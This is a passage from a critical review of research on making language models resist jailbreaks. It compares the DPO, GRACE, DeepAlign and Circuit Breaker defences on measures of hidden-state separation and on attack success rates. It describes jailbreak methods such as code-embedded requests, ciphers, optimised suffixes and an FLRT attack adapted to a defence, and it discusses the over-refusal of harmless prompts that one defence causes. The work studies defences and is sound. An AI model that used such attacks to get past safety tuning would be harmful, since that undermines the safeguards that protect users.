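The two DPO versions allow a closer comparison. The higher learning rate gave the wider gap, and the success rate of attacks with mixed operators fell from 56.1% to 31.5%. But the success rate rose by 3.7 points for mixed operands and by 2.5 points for unfamiliar operators. With 1,000 test inputs, the sampling error in each figure is only about one point. The wider gap didn't make these last two attacks harder, but it's too early to conclude that it makes them easier, because another training run might give a different result.

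This is probably because mixed operands trigger the weight change ΔW hardly any more than safe inputs do. Strengthening ΔW therefore can't stop them, even though it pushes ordinary unsafe inputs further from safe ones and widens the measured gap. An input with mixed operators, however, still contains one unsafe operator, which probably triggers ΔW to some extent.

Another result suggests that the wider-gap methods also help outside jailbreaks, but its meaning is uncertain. The paper reports that, at the higher learning rate, the model carried out unsafe instructions 5.0% of the time after unlearning, 11.8% after DPO and 51.6% after supervised tuning. These figures can't refer to the ordinary unsafe inputs, since every version gave the null token on at least 99.6% of those. They may come from the three grammars left out of safety tuning. If so, DPO and unlearning taught the model to refuse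 unfamiliar, undisguised unsafe inputs much more reliably than supervised tuning did.

All of these comparisons vary the training method, which changes both the gap and the model's behaviour. Scaling ΔW directly comes closer to testing whether a wider gap causes resistance to attack. It did make the supervised version more resistant, but it also strengthens refusal as well as separation. A more direct approach is to make separation part of the training objective.

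### GRACE

Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, argue that DPO separates safe material from openly unsafe material but leaves jailbreaks close to the safe material. In their plot of a DPO-tuned model, the safe and unsafe centroids are 5.16 apart, while the safe and jailbreak centroids are 0.57 apart. Most studies report the distance between safe and plainly harmful prompts, which would not reveal this weakness.

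In the same study, using DPO to train two models to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones on adversarial prompts reduced attack success only from 67.4% to 63.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 65.1% to 61.7% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Their alternative, GRACE (geometric representation-aware contrastive enhancement), combines the hidden states of all layers into one weighted average, as AQI does. It adds three penalties to a loss similar to DPO's:

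$$\max(0,\,M-\lVert\tilde h_s-\tilde h_u\rVert) + \max(0,\,M-\lVert\tilde h_s-\tilde h_j\rVert) + \max(0,\,\lVert\tilde h_u-\tilde h_j\rVert-\delta)$$

Here $\tilde h_s$, $\tilde h_u$ and $\tilde h_j$ are the averaged vectors for a safe, an unsafe and a jailbreak example. The first two terms push the safe example at least $M$ away from the others, and the third pulls the unsafe and jailbreak examples to within $\delta$ of each other. After training, the safe and jailbreak centroids are 5.31 apart instead of 0.57.

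This looks like a direct test of whether separation protects a model, but GRACE leaves the original model frozen. It trains only the layer weights and a new component that replaces or supplements the output layer. If $d_\ell$ is the difference between the safe and jailbreak centroids at layer $\ell$, then the distance between the averaged centroids obeys

$$\Big\lVert\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell\Big\rVert \le \max_\ell \lVert d_\ell\rVert$$

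because the weights $\alpha_\ell$ are non-negative and sum to 1. If the reported distances refer to these averages, at least one layer of the frozen model must already have had its safe and jailbreak centroids 5.31 or more apart. GRACE would then have found a separation that was already there, without moving any prompt inside the model. Any gain in resistance would come from the new output component making use of it.

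The size of that gain is uncertain because Khanna and colleagues call their claimed 35–39% reduction in attack success absolute in one passage but present it as relative in a figure. The relative reading fits better with their statement that GRACE outperforms DPO by a factor of six to eight, since DPO's relative reduction was about 5%. On that reading, attack success in Llama-3-8B would fall from 67.4% to between 41% and 44%. This would be a real improvement, but the model would still be easy to attack.

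There is little evidence of how GRACE affects a model's other abilities or how well it would withstand a determined attacker. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it on instruction-following benchmarks. Their 9,000 attack prompts draw on earlier publications, so nobody designed them to defeat GRACE. The three groups of examples also come from different datasets, with exam questions as the safe group, so differences in subject and style may account for part of the separation.

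There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper as a whole. It ranks 21 models by a separation index that requires hidden states, but the list includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose hidden states are not available to outside researchers. The bibliography also credits one article to "John Doe and Jane Smith", which looks like a placeholder.

### DeepAlign

*Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Bleeding Pathways*) provides a stronger test. Its method, DeepAlign, changes the model's weights, and the paper reports the effects on both attacks and harmless requests. However, DeepAlign concerns the separation of answers more than the separation of prompts.

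Zhang and colleagues started from the observation that safety tuning mainly affects the beginning of an answer. They gave models harmful requests followed by harmful answers, one token at a time, and measured how unlikely each next token was under the model. The first token was by far the least likely. From the second to the eighth, the harmful answer was about as likely under Llama-3-8B-Instruct as under the untuned base model. Hidden states for harmful and benign answers also became harder to tell apart as the answer grew longer. A gap measured at the end of the prompt can't reveal this weakness, because the model hasn't written anything yet.

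DeepAlign trains the model to return to a safe answer after a harmful beginning. For each harmful request, the model first writes a harmless version with similar wording and then answers that version. The training input consists of the harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then the rest of the harmless one. The loss is

$$-\alpha\cos\big(h_{c},\,h^{\text{safe}}_{c}-h^{\text{bad}}_{c}\big)-\beta\cos\big(h_{a},\,h^{\text{safe}}_{a}-h^{\text{bad}}_{a}\big)$$

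where $h_c$ stands for the hidden states at the last few tokens of the harmful context and $h_a$ for those in the safe answer that follows. The "safe" and "bad" vectors come from a frozen copy of the model, which reads the harmless conversation for the first and the mixed one for the second. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two parts. A second loss keeps the hidden states for benign conversations close to what they were.

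Pushing harmful states in a safe direction can increase their separation from safe states. Suppose the safe state is (3, 1) and the harmful state is (3, −1), so that they share a large first component and lie 37 degrees apart. The safe direction is their difference, safe minus harmful, which is (0, 2). If training turns the harmful state to point in that direction and leaves the safe state unchanged, the angle between them grows to 72 degrees, because the harmful state loses the first component they shared.

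The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It also includes Circuit Breaker, an earlier defence that trains a model so that its hidden states for harmful conversations differ as much as possible from their original values. The first seven rows give attack success, so lower is better.

| Test | No defence | Circuit Breaker | DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
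| Code Attack (request hidden in code) | 89.8% | 45.2% | 0% |
| DRA (request in disguised pieces) | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CipherChat (encoded text) | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 30.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| FLRT (long optimised prompt) | 94.6% | 81.0% | 6.0% |
| SCAV (direct change to hidden states) | 66.9% | 59.2% | 7.9% |
| Harmless but sensitive prompts refused | 11.9% | 53.7% | 10.1% |
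| Harder prompts of the same kind refused | 84.5% | 99.2% | 81.5% |
| Answers preferred over GPT-4's | 30.1% | 29.9% | 29.6% |

Over-refusal clearly confounds Circuit Breaker's results. The method cut GCG success from 30.2% to 1.7%, but refusals of harmless, sensitive-sounding prompts rose from 11.9% to 53.7%. Scores on a general test of answer quality fell by only 0.2 points, so that test barely reflected the problem. DeepAlign resisted the attacks at least as well and refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the original model, so over-refusal doesn't explain its results.

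Both defences move the hidden states for harmful conversations by design, yet FLRT succeeded 81.0% of the time against one and 6.0% against the other, so moving them is evidently not enough to protect a model. The difference may come from where each defence moves the hidden states or from what else it trains the model to do.

DeepAlign trains a model both to recover from a harmful beginning and to give relevant harmless answers instead of stock refusals, so it is hard to tell how much of its robustness comes from separation. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to these more varied answers. The dual-objective method proposed in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* also trains a model to refuse after a partly harmful answer. It starts from DPO's objective, adds unlearning of harmful knowledge, and reportedly makes models much more robust against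 many kinds of jailbreak. Learning to recover might therefore explain much of DeepAlign's robustness, with greater separation as a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepAlign against an attacker who adapts to the defence. They used FLRT, an attack that makes a malicious copy of the target model, then searches for a prompt that leads the target to begin a harmful answer and to reproduce the copy's hidden states at a chosen layer. They extended it so that the copy could corrupt the same layers DeepAlign had trained. Each request took about three hours, so they limited the test to 100. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 3% to 7% of the time when it targeted the trained layers and 2% to 5% when it targeted earlier ones.

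Those figures are low for an attack that nearly always beats the undefended model. But the adapted attack did barely better than ordinary FLRT, which succeeded 6.0% of the time on the full set of requests. Either the defence has no easy weakness in those layers or this adaptation was a poor way to find one. Attackers can optimise prompts against an activation-based check just as they can against a model's answers, so resistance to one adapted attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.
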